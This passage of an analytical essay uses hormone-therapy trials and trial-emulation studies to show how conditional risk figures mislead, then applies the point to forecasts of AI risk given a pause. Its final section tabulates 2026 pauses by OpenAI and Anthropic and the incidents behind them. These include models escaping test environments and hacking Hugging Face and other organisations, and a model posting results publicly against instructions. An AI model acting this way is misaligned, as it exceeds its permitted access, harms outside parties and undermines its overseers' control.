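The relative hazard fell from 1.52 in the first year to 1.00 in the second, 0.87 in the third and 0.67 in the fourth and fifth. Within the first year it was highest in the first four months, at 2.30. Blood clots in the veins were nearly three times as common among women taking hormones.

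HERS studied only women with heart disease, so it left open whether hormones could prevent the disease in healthy women. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), an American research program, tested this in two trials of women aged 50 to 79, with an average age of about 63. One compared combined therapy with placebo in women with a uterus, and the other compared estrogen alone with placebo in women who had had a hysterectomy. The monitoring board stopped the first trial in July 2002 after judging that the harms exceeded the benefits. The second also ended early, in 2004, mainly because of strokes.

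| | Combined therapy (2002) | Estrogen alone (2004) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women randomized | 16,608 | 10,739 |
| Heart disease, hazard ratio | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12) |
| Heart disease, cases per 10,000 women a year | 37 on hormones, 30 on placebo | 49 on hormones, 54 on placebo |
| Stroke, hazard ratio | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 1.39 (1.10 to 1.77) |
| Stroke, cases per 10,000 women a year | 29 on hormones, 21 on placebo | 44 on hormones, 32 on placebo |
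| Breast cancer, hazard ratio | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 0.77 (0.59 to 1.01) |
| Breast cancer, cases per 10,000 women a year | 38 on hormones, 30 on placebo | 26 on hormones, 33 on placebo |

The absolute differences are small. Combined therapy caused about 7 extra cases of heart disease a year per 10,000 women. A commentator at Relias Media, who had long argued that any breast cancer risk must be modest, pointed out that the alarming 26% increase in breast cancer came to 8 extra cases a year per 10,000 women. Still, tens of millions of prescriptions rested partly on the belief that hormones prevented heart disease, and neither trial found that benefit. For combined therapy, the trial's risk ratio for heart disease was 1.29, about twice the 0.64 found in the nurses' cohort.

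### Healthier users as the explanation

After the WHI reported in 2002, many people concluded that women who chose hormones had been healthier, better educated and better off than women who didn't, and that the cohort studies had attributed the benefits of good habits and good incomes to the hormones. Hulley and colleagues had raised this possibility in 1998. The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote on his blog in 2005 that the treated and untreated women "differed systematically". *Results of Observational Studies* lists hormone therapy, antioxidants and folic acid as well-known cases in which trials overturned the findings of cohort studies.

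On this account, healthy-user bias made hormone therapy look more beneficial than it was, the opposite of the error with digoxin. Coordination capacity could likewise make an AI pause look more beneficial than it would be.

The data fit this explanation only in part. The nurses' figures were badly wrong about heart disease but close to right about stroke. Among nurses on combined therapy, the relative risk of stroke was 1.45 (1.10 to 1.92), and the WHI trial later found 1.41. Smoking, high blood pressure and poverty raise the risk of both diseases, so if healthy habits had made hormones seem to protect against heart disease, they should also have hidden much of the increase in stroke risk. This argument isn't decisive, because some risk factors, such as cholesterol, matter more for heart attacks than for strokes.

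Under Cornfield's rule, from the first section, an unrecorded disadvantage could turn a true ratio of 1.29 into an apparent 0.64 only if it at least doubled the risk of heart disease. It would also have to be at least twice as common among the nurses who never took hormones, even after the researchers had allowed for weight, smoking and blood pressure. Wealth and education might differ that much in the general population, but it is harder to see how they would among nurses alone.

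### When the counting starts

A trial counts heart attacks from the day a woman starts treatment, but the cohort studies mostly enrolled women who were already taking hormones, many of them for years, and compared them with women who weren't.

*Point*, an essay about studies of people already taking a drug, explains why this matters. The trials found that the risk of a heart attack rose in the first years on combined therapy and then fell. Most current users in the cohorts had passed through that period before follow-up began, so women whose hormones had caused an early heart attack were missing from the group of healthy current users. Epidemiologists call this prevalent-user bias, where a prevalent user is someone already taking the drug when a study begins.

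In an invented example, 1,000 of 2,000 women start hormones and the other 1,000 do not. In each group, 100 women have fragile arteries, and only they have heart attacks. Hormones double these women's risk in the first year, from 20% to 40%. After that, hormones have no effect, and fragile women in both groups have a 20% risk.

| Heart attacks | Women who start hormones | Women who do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
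| First year | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |
| Second year, among women with no heart attack so far | 12 of 960 (1.25%) | 16 of 980 (1.63%) |
| Both years | 52 of 1,000 (5.2%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

A study that enrolled these women at the start of the second year would find a relative risk of 0.77, which would suggest that hormones protect the heart, although the true relative risk over both years is 1.44. By the second year, the hormones had already harmed the women who were susceptible, so the survivors were a healthier group than the untreated women, 80 of whom were still fragile. This happens even though the treated and untreated groups were equally healthy, wealthy and careful at the outset.

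The falling yearly relative hazards in HERS have the same weakness, although it was a randomized trial. Randomization made the groups alike at the start, but by the fourth year the comparison covered only women who had not yet had an event. The relative hazard of 0.67 could therefore mean that hormones had become protective or that they had already harmed the most vulnerable women.

In the nurses' data, women in their first two recorded years of use contributed only 15% of current users' observation time and 18 of the 259 coronary events among current users. The researchers also counted some early users as non-users, because they classified each woman by what she reported on a questionnaire at the start of each two-year period. A nurse who began hormones three months after returning her form, and had a heart attack six months later, counted as a woman who had never taken them.

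Grodstein and colleagues looked for early harm and instead found a relative risk of 0.40 among women in their first recorded year of use, based on nine events. The women had to be taking hormones and free of heart disease when they filled in the questionnaire, and the researchers estimated that the recorded length of use was about a year too short on average. If the danger is greatest in the first four months, as it seemed to be in HERS, this comparison would mostly miss it.

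A forecast can have the same fault. An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe "given a ten-year pause" leaves out every pause that collapsed after six months, including any whose collapse increased the risk.

### The nurses' data, re-analyzed as a trial

The remedy is to decide what trial one would have run, then analyze the observational data as if they came from that trial. Hernán and Robins (2016), in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, call this imagined experiment the target trial. The researcher writes down who could have joined, which treatments the trial would have compared, when follow-up would have begun and which outcome it would have measured, then finds a counterpart for each in the records. This makes two of the mistakes above hard to make, because no trial enrolls people years after they start treatment or classifies them by what they were doing at some other date.

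*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) did this with the Nurses' Health Study, taking the WHI trial of combined therapy as its target. The researchers treated the study as a sequence of trials, each comparing eligible women who started combined therapy at that time with eligible women who did not. They followed both groups whatever the women did later, as the WHI investigators had. This intention-to-treat analysis blurs the effect of a drug, because women who stop taking it still count as treated. The researchers therefore also made estimates using inverse probability weighting (the method from the zidovudine study) to allow for women who stopped or started therapy later.

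| Hazard ratio for heart disease, starters against non-starters | Intention to treat | Allowing for women who stopped or started later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) | 1.61 (0.97 to 2.66) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) | 0.98 (0.66 to 1.49) |
| Women within 10 years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 0.54 (0.19 to 1.51) |
| Other women | 1.12 (0.84 to 1.48) | 1.20 (0.78 to 1.84) |

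The second row shows no protective effect, and the first row points to harm. Both rows use data from the same cohort that had suggested hormones cut heart disease by more than a third.

The gap can be divided roughly into two factors. The trial's 1.29 is about 2.0 times the 0.64 that Grodstein and colleagues found for combined therapy. Replacing current users with starters raises the nurses' figure to 0.96, a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about 1.3. Counting women who had stopped their pills does not explain the factor of 1.5, because allowing for them gives 0.98. The division is approximate because the two analyses did not cover exactly the same women and years.

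Hernán and colleagues conclude that differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause could largely explain the remaining gap between their estimates and the trial's. Early harm weighs more heavily in a short study, and the WHI trial lasted about five years, while the nurses were followed for longer. Many women in the trial were well past menopause when they started therapy, and the nurses' results looked worse in such women. The intervals are wide, though, and all include 1. The factor of 1.3 is also small enough to be partly due to chance.

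### How much confounding remains

The re-analysis reduces the role of confounding but doesn't eliminate it. Counting current users instead of starters leaves out the dangerous first months, and it also compares women who tolerated hormones well enough to stay on them for years with women who never took them. Some of the factor of 1.5 is therefore probably healthy-user bias.

There is also reason to doubt that early harm alone could have so large an effect. My invented example put all the heart attacks in a tenth of the women. In the WHI trial, only about 2% of the women on combined therapy had a coronary event in five years. Losing so few women can't make the remaining group much healthier unless the risk was extremely concentrated in the women who were lost.

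The WHI allowed a better test because it ran a large cohort study alongside its trials and defined diseases the same way in both. Prentice, Langer and colleagues compared the two in 2005. After adjustment for age alone, the cohort's hazard ratios for combined therapy were 39% to 48% lower than the trial's for heart disease, stroke and blood clots. Adjusting for recorded confounders as well narrowed the difference to between 30% and 38%, which closes roughly a quarter of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The two sets of results came fairly close only when the researchers also allowed for the time since each woman had started hormones, and some difference remained for stroke. They attributed the discrepancy to both ordinary confounding and time since starting.

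This seems the most defensible reading of the evidence. In the study of nurses, adjusting for the recorded confounders moved the estimate only from 0.54 to 0.64. The small change gave false reassurance, because the researchers could measure only a minor part of the confounding.

Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, reviewed publications comparing the two kinds of study and found that they agree on an early rise in heart disease and a later rise in breast cancer. They agree less about women who start hormones soon after menopause. The clinical review *Assessing benefits and risks of hormone therapy in 2008* interpreted the trials as confirming that hormones are safe and beneficial for women under 60 and within 10 years of menopause. Prentice, Manson and colleagues (2009), in *Benefits and Risks of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*,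 analyzed the WHI data on these women and found little support for a heart benefit or a favorable overall balance of benefits and risks.

The dispute affects how much of the benefit found in the cohort studies can be attributed to bias, including confounding. If hormones do protect younger women, part of that benefit was real, since the nurses tended to start taking them near menopause.

### Deaths, and the change to the warnings

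All-cause mortality is a cruder comparison. In the Nurses' Health Study, women taking hormones had a relative risk of death of 0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) compared with never-users, and 0.80 after ten or more years of use. The WHI investigators followed the women in both trials through the end of 2014, by which time 7,489 had died. The pooled hazard ratio for death was 0.99 (0.94 to 1.03).

The two figures are not quite comparable, because most of the trial follow-up came after the women had stopped their study pills, which would dilute any effect, and because the trial participants were older when they began. But if the drug cut deaths by a third while women took it, it would probably have produced some visible difference between the groups over 7,489 deaths. The healthy-user explanation looks strong here, since hormones could hardly influence many of the causes of death, while a person's general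 health and circumstances affect nearly all of them.

The WHI results also led to a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, on American hormone products from 2003. It covered heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and dementia. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would have manufacturers remove most of this language from the box. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining for estrogen-only products that act on the whole body. Officials argued that the old warnings had frightened younger women away from treatment, and that results from women in their sixties and seventies did not apply to them.

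Much of this was uncontroversial. Gynecologists had long objected to the warning on low-dose vaginal estrogen, very little of which reaches the bloodstream. Critics objected that the FDA had relied on a panel of invited experts instead of a formal advisory committee, and they disputed some of the FDA's claims. The announcement suggested that women who start hormone therapy within ten years of menopause might reduce their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50%. That is about what the cohorts had reported before the trials, but neither WHI trial established any reduction in heart disease. The age of the trial participants is a good reason to doubt that the WHI's harms apply to a woman of 52, but it is not a reason to accept the cohort estimate, which had faults unrelated to age.

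### Copying trials on purpose

Hormone therapy is a famous case because the cohort studies and trials disagreed, so it can't show how often observational studies go wrong. Finding that out requires comparing many observational studies with trials, including obscure ones. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* made this comparison across 29 reviews of drug research. On average the observational estimates were close to those from trials, with a median ratio of 0.92 between them, but the two differed greatly in 43% of comparisons. In 18% they pointed in opposite directions and the difference between them was statistically significant.

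Many of those studies had asked slightly different questions from the trials. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to remove that difference. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) copied 32 drug trials as closely as they could in American insurance records. They included only patients who were starting a drug and, where they could, compared them with patients starting another drug, so that everyone had a reason for treatment. They matched patients by propensity score on more than 100 characteristics recorded beforehand, and publicly registered each plan before analyzing any outcomes.

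The correlation between the trial results and the copies' results was 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. In 75% of pairs, the two results differed by no more than chance could explain. In 66%, the copy's estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The copies had no general tendency to make the drugs look better or worse than the trials did, but an individual hazard ratio could be off by a factor of almost 1.5 in either direction.

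Four of the pairs illustrate the pattern of errors. The outcome is hip fracture for HORIZON, flare-ups of lung disease for IMPACT, and heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths for the other two.

| Trial | Treatment | Trial result | Crude estimate from records | Adjusted estimate from records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HORIZON | Zoledronic acid for osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
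| IMPACT | Three-drug inhaler against a two-drug one | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |
| LEADER | Liraglutide for diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Saxagliptin for diabetes | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The crude estimates in the first two rows make a useful drug look useless or harmful, as with digoxin. Those in the other two make the drug look better than it is, as with hormones. Matching corrected most of the error for HORIZON and LEADER but about half for SAVOR-TIMI, where Wang and Schneeweiss had expected difficulty. The trial used a placebo, which insurance records don't contain, so they substituted patients on a much older and cheaper class of diabetes drug. People who get an expensive new drug tend to be wealthier, and insurance claims record income poorly.

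The observational copy of IMPACT went wrong for another reason. The trial made patients stop their usual inhalers on the day of randomization, which doctors don't do in ordinary practice and which can itself bring on flare-ups. The trial and the copy therefore measured somewhat different effects, and perfect data on every confounder would not have reconciled them. When follow-up started was again a problem in the copies of three trials of drugs given in hospital after a heart attack or similar emergency. The records showed only prescriptions filled after discharge, so the copies left out the first days of treatment and anyone who died during those days.

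Wang and Schneeweiss also checked control outcomes, for which they roughly knew what result to expect. For example, two drugs that prevent blood clots should not differ in how often patients are hospitalized with pneumonia. In the copy of one such trial, TRITON, patients on the newer drug had fewer of these admissions (0.83, interval 0.73 to 0.95), which suggests that they were healthier to begin with. Of 35 such checks, 83% came out as expected. A failed check was a poor predictor of failure on the main question, though, since five of the six copies that failed one still agreed well with their trials.

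Agreement depended heavily on how closely a copy could follow its trial. Among the 16 closest copies, the correlation with the trial results was 0.93 and 88% of estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval, compared with 0.53 and half among the other 16. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* attributed a large share of the mismatches to three features: treatment that began in hospital, patients stopping earlier drugs at randomization, and benefits that took a long time to appear.

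These numbers are probably a best case. The researchers picked trials that insurance records could plausibly reproduce, and they sorted the copies into close and less close only after seeing the results. They also knew how 30 of the trials had turned out. The other two, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, were still running when the researchers registered and finished the copies, so these two are the cleanest tests. The copies gave 0.91 for CAROLINA and 1.35 for PRONOUNCE, and the trials later reported 0.98 and 1.28.

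*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) later extended the comparison to 106 pairs from 49 studies, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation fell to 0.58. It was 0.83 among the 62 pairs that met the criteria for a close copy, which the reviewers this time had set in advance.

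## Two calculations of how a pause-conditional figure can mislead

An estimate of AI risk given a pause could make pausing look worse than it is, as happened with digoxin, or better, as happened with hormone therapy. The two calculations below show how. All the inputs about AI are invented for illustration. In both calculations, a pause means that governments halt the training of the largest AI models for one year.

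### Calculation 1: alarm as the common cause

Suppose there is a 30% chance of an alarm. Governments have a 50% chance of pausing after an alarm and a 5% chance without one. After an alarm, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if they carry on and 25% if they pause. Without an alarm, it is 5% if they carry on and 3% if they pause. Pausing therefore lowers the risk by roughly two-fifths with or without an alarm.

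The table shows 20,000 imagined futures that follow these rates exactly.

| | Governments pause | Governments do not pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 750 of 3,000 end in catastrophe (25%) | 1,200 of 3,000 (40%) |
| No alarm | 21 of 700 (3%) | 665 of 13,300 (5%) |
| All futures | 771 of 3,700 (20.8%) | 1,865 of 16,300 (11.4%) |

The bottom row contains the conditional probabilities. A forecaster who accepted the inputs and calculated correctly would put the risk at 20.8% given a pause and 11.4% given none. Anyone who read those figures as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing nearly doubles the risk.

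To find the real effect, we apply the adjustment formula from the first section, which weights each risk by how common alarms are overall.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments always pause | 0.3 × 25% = 7.5% | 0.7 × 3% = 2.1% | 9.6% |
| Governments never pause | 0.3 × 40% = 12% | 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% | 15.5% |

Choosing a pause lowers the risk by 5.9 percentage points, but the risk conditional on a pause is 9.4 points higher than the risk conditional on no pause. The conditional comparison is therefore off by 15.3 points, because 81% of the futures with a pause had an alarm, compared with 18% of the futures without a pause.

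VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, give a formula that divides such an error into parts. Alarms are 51.1 points more common among paused futures than among all futures, and under a pause an alarm adds 22 points to the risk, so the figure for pausing is 0.511 × 22 = 11.2 points too high. Among unpaused futures, alarms are 11.6 points less common than overall and add 35 points to the risk, so the figure for not pausing is 0.116 × 35 = 4.1 points too low. The two errors add up to the 15.3 points.

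VanderWeele and Arah note that the formula works even if the confounder does not cause the outcome, so the error is the same size for an alarm that only reveals an existing danger.

The result depends on how selectively governments pause. If they paused 26% of the time without an alarm, instead of 5%, the two conditional figures would both be about 13%, and pausing would appear to have no effect. If they paused 50% of the time whether or not there was an alarm, there would be no error.

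Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, found the same dependence in simulated studies of patients on ventilators. Their simulated treatment had an odds ratio for death of 0.6, which would cut a typical patient's risk from 35% to 24%. In one scenario, patients with a 15% risk of death got the treatment 30% of the time and patients with a 75% risk got it 60% of the time. The unadjusted odds ratio was then 1.0, so the treatment appeared to have no effect. When those treatment rates were 15% and 85%, the odds ratio was 1.6, and the treatment appeared harmful. The governments in calculation 1 are more selective than the simulated doctors in either scenario, since they are ten times as likely to pause after an alarm as without one.

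### Calculation 2: coordination capacity as the common cause

In the second calculation, there are no alarms, and pausing does not affect the risk of catastrophe. The probability that companies and governments have a high capacity to act together is 40%. Governments pause with probability 50% if capacity is high and 10% if it is low. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if capacity is high and 30% if it is low.

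| | Governments pause | Governments do not pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High capacity | 400 of 4,000 end in catastrophe (10%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) |
| Low capacity | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 3,240 of 10,800 (30%) |
| All futures | 760 of 5,200 (14.6%) | 3,640 of 14,800 (24.6%) |

The conditional figures are now 14.6% given a pause and 24.6% given none. The risk is 22% whatever governments choose (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%), but these figures make a pause appear to cut it by about two-fifths.

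Here high capacity lowers the risk by 20 percentage points with or without a pause, so VanderWeele and Arah's formula reduces to multiplying that effect by the difference in how often capacity is high. Capacity is high in 77% of the futures with a pause and 27% of those without one, a difference of 50 percentage points. The error is therefore 0.5 × −20 = −10 percentage points.

The link between capacity and risk is an assumption. A government that can stop its companies can also push them into a race. If high capacity mostly led to racing, it would raise the risk and reverse the error.

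### Which way the error runs

A common cause makes pausing look worse than it is if it pushes the chance of a pause and the risk of catastrophe in the same direction, as alarm does. If it pushes them in opposite directions, as capacity does in calculation 2, pausing looks better than it is. Fierce competition between companies also has this second effect, because it makes pauses rarer and catastrophe likelier.

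Several such causes probably operate at once, and the direction of the total error depends on which is stronger. The medical cases cannot settle this because they include errors in both directions. Someone who cites digoxin to argue that a high risk figure makes pausing look worse than it is assumes that alarm affects the figure more than capacity does. Someone who cites hormone therapy to argue that a low figure makes pausing look better than it is assumes the reverse. Either assumption needs evidence about AI companies and governments.

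The two errors can also cancel. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) gives an abstract example in which a treatment has no effect and two confounders offset each other exactly. The crude comparison correctly shows no effect, but adjusting for either confounder alone introduces an error.

The same thing can happen with alarm and capacity. Suppose that each is equally likely to be present or absent, that neither affects the other, and that pausing again does nothing. The starting risk is 25%. An alarm adds 20 points to it and high capacity subtracts 20. The chance of a pause starts at 10%, and an alarm and high capacity each add 30 points. Over 4,000 futures:

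| | Governments pause | Governments do not pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm, low capacity | 180 of 400 end in catastrophe (45%) | 270 of 600 (45%) |
| Alarm, high capacity | 175 of 700 (25%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| No alarm, low capacity | 25 of 100 (25%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| No alarm, high capacity | 20 of 400 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| All futures | 400 of 1,600 (25%) | 600 of 2,400 (25%) |

The bottom row correctly shows no effect. But an analyst who knows that an alarm has happened and doesn't know the capacity will combine the top two rows, which gives a risk of 32.3% with a pause (355 of 1,100) and 38.3% without one (345 of 900). The pause now appears to lower the risk by 6 points, because accounting for the alarm removes the error that made pausing look worse but not the error from ignoring capacity, which makes pausing look better.

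Slightly different inputs would make the risks unequal in the crude comparison. If an alarm added 30 points to the risk instead of 20, pausing would look about 3 points worse than not pausing.

The formula can also be used to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain an observed difference. VanderWeele and Arah do this with a study of blocked heart arteries. After adjustment for 74 recorded characteristics, 67% of patients who had bypass surgery were free of symptoms six months later, compared with 36% of those treated with drugs. If some unrecorded trait were 60 percentage points more common among the surgical patients, it would have to raise the chance of relief by almost 52 points to explain the whole 31-point gap, which VanderWeele and Arah think unlikely.

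The forecaster in the first section, who put the risk at 20% with a pause and 10% without one, could do a similar calculation. If this forecaster thinks alarms are 60 points more common in futures with a pause, and that an alarm adds 25 points to the risk, alarm accounts for 15 points of the difference (0.6 × 25). The two figures differ by only 10 points, so these estimates imply that the pause itself lowers the risk by 5 points. This shortcut works only if an alarm adds the same number of points with or without a pause. Otherwise the forecaster needs the longer version in calculation 1. The shortcut also leaves out capacity, which would require a second correction in the opposite direction.

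### Reading the figure once the alarm is known

In calculation 1, the right comparison changes once an alarm has happened. The government must then choose between the risks in the top row of the table, 25% with a pause and 40% without one. It should ignore the 20.8% and 11.4% it may have read in a report the year before.

The 11.4% figure is the more dangerous of the two because most of the unpaused futures it covers had no alarm. A government that carried on after an alarm because "the risk without a pause is only 11%" would be running a risk of 40%.

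What the news of a pause does to a forecaster's estimate also depends on what the forecaster already knows. These are the correct probabilities under the inputs of calculation 1:

| What the forecaster knows | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 13.2% |
| Governments have paused, for unknown reasons | 20.8% |
| There has been an alarm, and governments have not decided | 32.5% |
| There has been an alarm, and governments have paused | 25% |
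| There has been an alarm, and governments have decided to carry on | 40% |

A forecaster who hears only that governments have paused should raise their risk estimate from 13.2% to 20.8%, because there was probably an alarm. A forecaster who already knew about the alarm should lower it from 32.5% to 25%. So a rise in forecasts on the day of a pause would be weak evidence that the pause was a mistake, because most forecasters may not have known how bad things were.

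Governments can also decide in advance what they would do after an alarm. The risk is 9.6% if they always pause and 15.5% if they never do. If they paused only after an alarm, the risk would be 11% (0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5%). That policy would achieve about three-quarters of the risk reduction from always pausing, and governments would have to halt training in only 30% of futures.

### Mild and severe alarms

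In calculation 1, all alarms are equally bad, so knowing that there has been an alarm is enough. Real alarms would vary in severity. For example, governments would worry less about an AI system that copied its own files to an outside server than about one that shut down a power grid.

Suppose that half of the alarms are mild and half severe. Governments pause after 80% of severe alarms and 20% of mild ones, so they still pause after half of all alarms. The risk after a severe alarm is 60% without a pause and 40% with one. After a mild alarm, it is 20% without a pause and 10% with one. Averaged over all alarms, the risk is still 40% without a pause and 25% with one. The 6,000 futures with an alarm now divide as follows.

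| | Governments pause | Governments do not pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe alarm | 960 of 2,400 end in catastrophe (40%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Mild alarm | 60 of 600 (10%) | 480 of 2,400 (20%) |
| All alarms | 1,020 of 3,000 (34%) | 840 of 3,000 (28%) |

Pausing lowers the risk substantially after either kind of alarm, but someone who knows only that there has been an alarm would see a higher risk with a pause (34%) than without one (28%). If governments responded less selectively, pausing after 60% of severe alarms and 40% of mild ones, the figures would be 28% with a pause and 36% without. This comparison correctly shows that pausing lowers the risk, but it shows about half of the true benefit.

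*Lost in the Bins* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains inside a broad category such as "alarm". For the effect on the treated group, this error is the difference between the average outcomes the two groups would have had without treatment. In the example, the futures in which governments paused would have had a 52% risk without the pause, because four-fifths of them followed a severe alarm. The futures in which governments carried on had a 28% risk, which is 24 points lower. A pause that lowered the risk by 18 points in the futures where it happened therefore appears to raise it by 6 points.

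Knowing whether an alarm occurred still helps, even without knowing its severity. This table covers all 20,000 futures, with and without alarms, and shows what an analyst would estimate for always pausing and for never pausing.

| What the analyst allows for | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 28.1% | 9.2% |
| Whether there was an alarm | 12.3% | 11.9% |
| Whether there was an alarm, and how severe | 9.6% | 15.5% |

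The middle row's adjustment removes most of the error but still doesn't show the benefit. Zhang and Lee (2024) prove in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* that such an adjustment always falls between the crude answer and the true one under certain conditions. Greater severity must never make treatment less likely or lower the risk, with or without treatment. The rough measure must depend only on severity and rise with it. Sorting a scale into "alarm" and "no alarm" automatically meets this last requirement.

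The other conditions could fail for AI. Governments might pause after a moderate alarm but race ahead after a severe one if they took the severe one as proof that AI had become a decisive weapon. A pause might also change which alarms are recorded, because a government that has halted training has time to investigate and may report incidents that a government in a hurry would miss. Zhang and Lee extend their result to several independent hidden causes, but only if all of them distort the comparison in the same direction. Alarm and capacity distort it in opposite directions, which is why learning about the alarm alone made the estimate worse in the example where the two errors cancelled.

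Sjoding and colleagues also tested how good a measure of severity has to be. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. With a measure scoring 0.70, and doctors much more likely to treat the sickest patients, nearly 90% of simulated studies with 1,000 patients found statistically significant harm from a treatment that did nothing. With 10,000 patients, all of them did. A larger study narrows the confidence interval around the wrong answer, and surveying more forecasters would do the same if none of them knew how severe the alarm was.

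Measures scoring 0.76 generally avoided these mistakes. Large studies with strong confounding needed a score of 0.85 when most patients had a low risk of death and a few had a very high one. Doctors' own predictions of who will die score about the same. The futures in these calculations resemble that population, because most carry a small risk and a minority carry a very large one.

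## What came before the AI pauses on record

Alarm can make pausing look more dangerous than it is only if pauses tend to follow alarms. That was an assumption in the calculations above, and it can be checked against the events of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, halted or delayed parts of their work at least ten times and explained why.

The accounts of these pauses resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient's illness, treatment and recovery. A case report has no comparison group, so it can't establish whether the treatment worked. But it usually records why the doctor chose the treatment, and the assumption is about such reasons.

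### Ten pauses in eight months

Developers first pre-train a large AI model on an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks in practice settings called environments, and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Companies also run cyber evaluations, usually in a closed test environment, to measure how well a model can break into computer systems.

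Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of such an environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. This is the Hugging Face incident in the table below. Astra was a more capable OpenAI model still in development at the time.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it paused | For how long | What came before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
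| April | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | About a month | Flawed environments were appearing faster than staff could check them |
| Disclosed 20 July | OpenAI | Internal use of a model built for very long tasks | Undisclosed | The model took actions that its users had not authorized |
| July | OpenAI | Use of its top models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | Restored in stages | The Hugging Face incident |
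| 7 August | OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Much of it still on hold on 18 August | Tests suggested that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest planned run | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra tests |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, with some still on hold on 31 August | Its models had broken into real organizations' systems during tests |
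| 20 September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Undisclosed | Its researchers raised safety concerns |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to the company |
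| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Until its safeguards against misuse improve | No specific incident |

OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, not a training run. The table omits suspensions of models that customers were already using, such as the one described in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

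### What prompted them

In the first eight rows, the company cited specific evidence of danger. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a hard problem for days. During limited use inside the company, it took steps that nobody had approved. In one case it posted its results on a public website despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

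OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two main reasons for the two-week pause of reinforcement learning. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Astra had no part in the incident. OpenAI was therefore responding both to harm that models had already done and to harm that a new model might be able to do.

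Anthropic's August pauses followed from OpenAI's concerns as well as its own. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own evaluation runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, then reported unauthorized actions by another Anthropic model in one of its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the pauses that followed. At least three rows of the table therefore trace back to the Hugging Face incident, so the eight cases are weaker evidence than eight unrelated cases would be.

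A list of pauses also leaves out the alarms that nobody acted on. An apparent example from August 2026 turned out to involve an unannounced pause. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked outside organizations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough and that it didn't need to slow down. The companies looked like two similar patients, only one of whom had been treated, until Anthropic revealed on 31 August that it had also paused some of its work over the previous month. They probably differed less in what they had done than in what they had announced.

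Outsiders can't count the alarms reliably either. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, but Google didn't disclose this until 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic's April freeze became public four months later. Companies may also have paused work in earlier years without telling anyone, although Axios suggested that OpenAI's decision of 7 August might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks.

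### A delay without an incident

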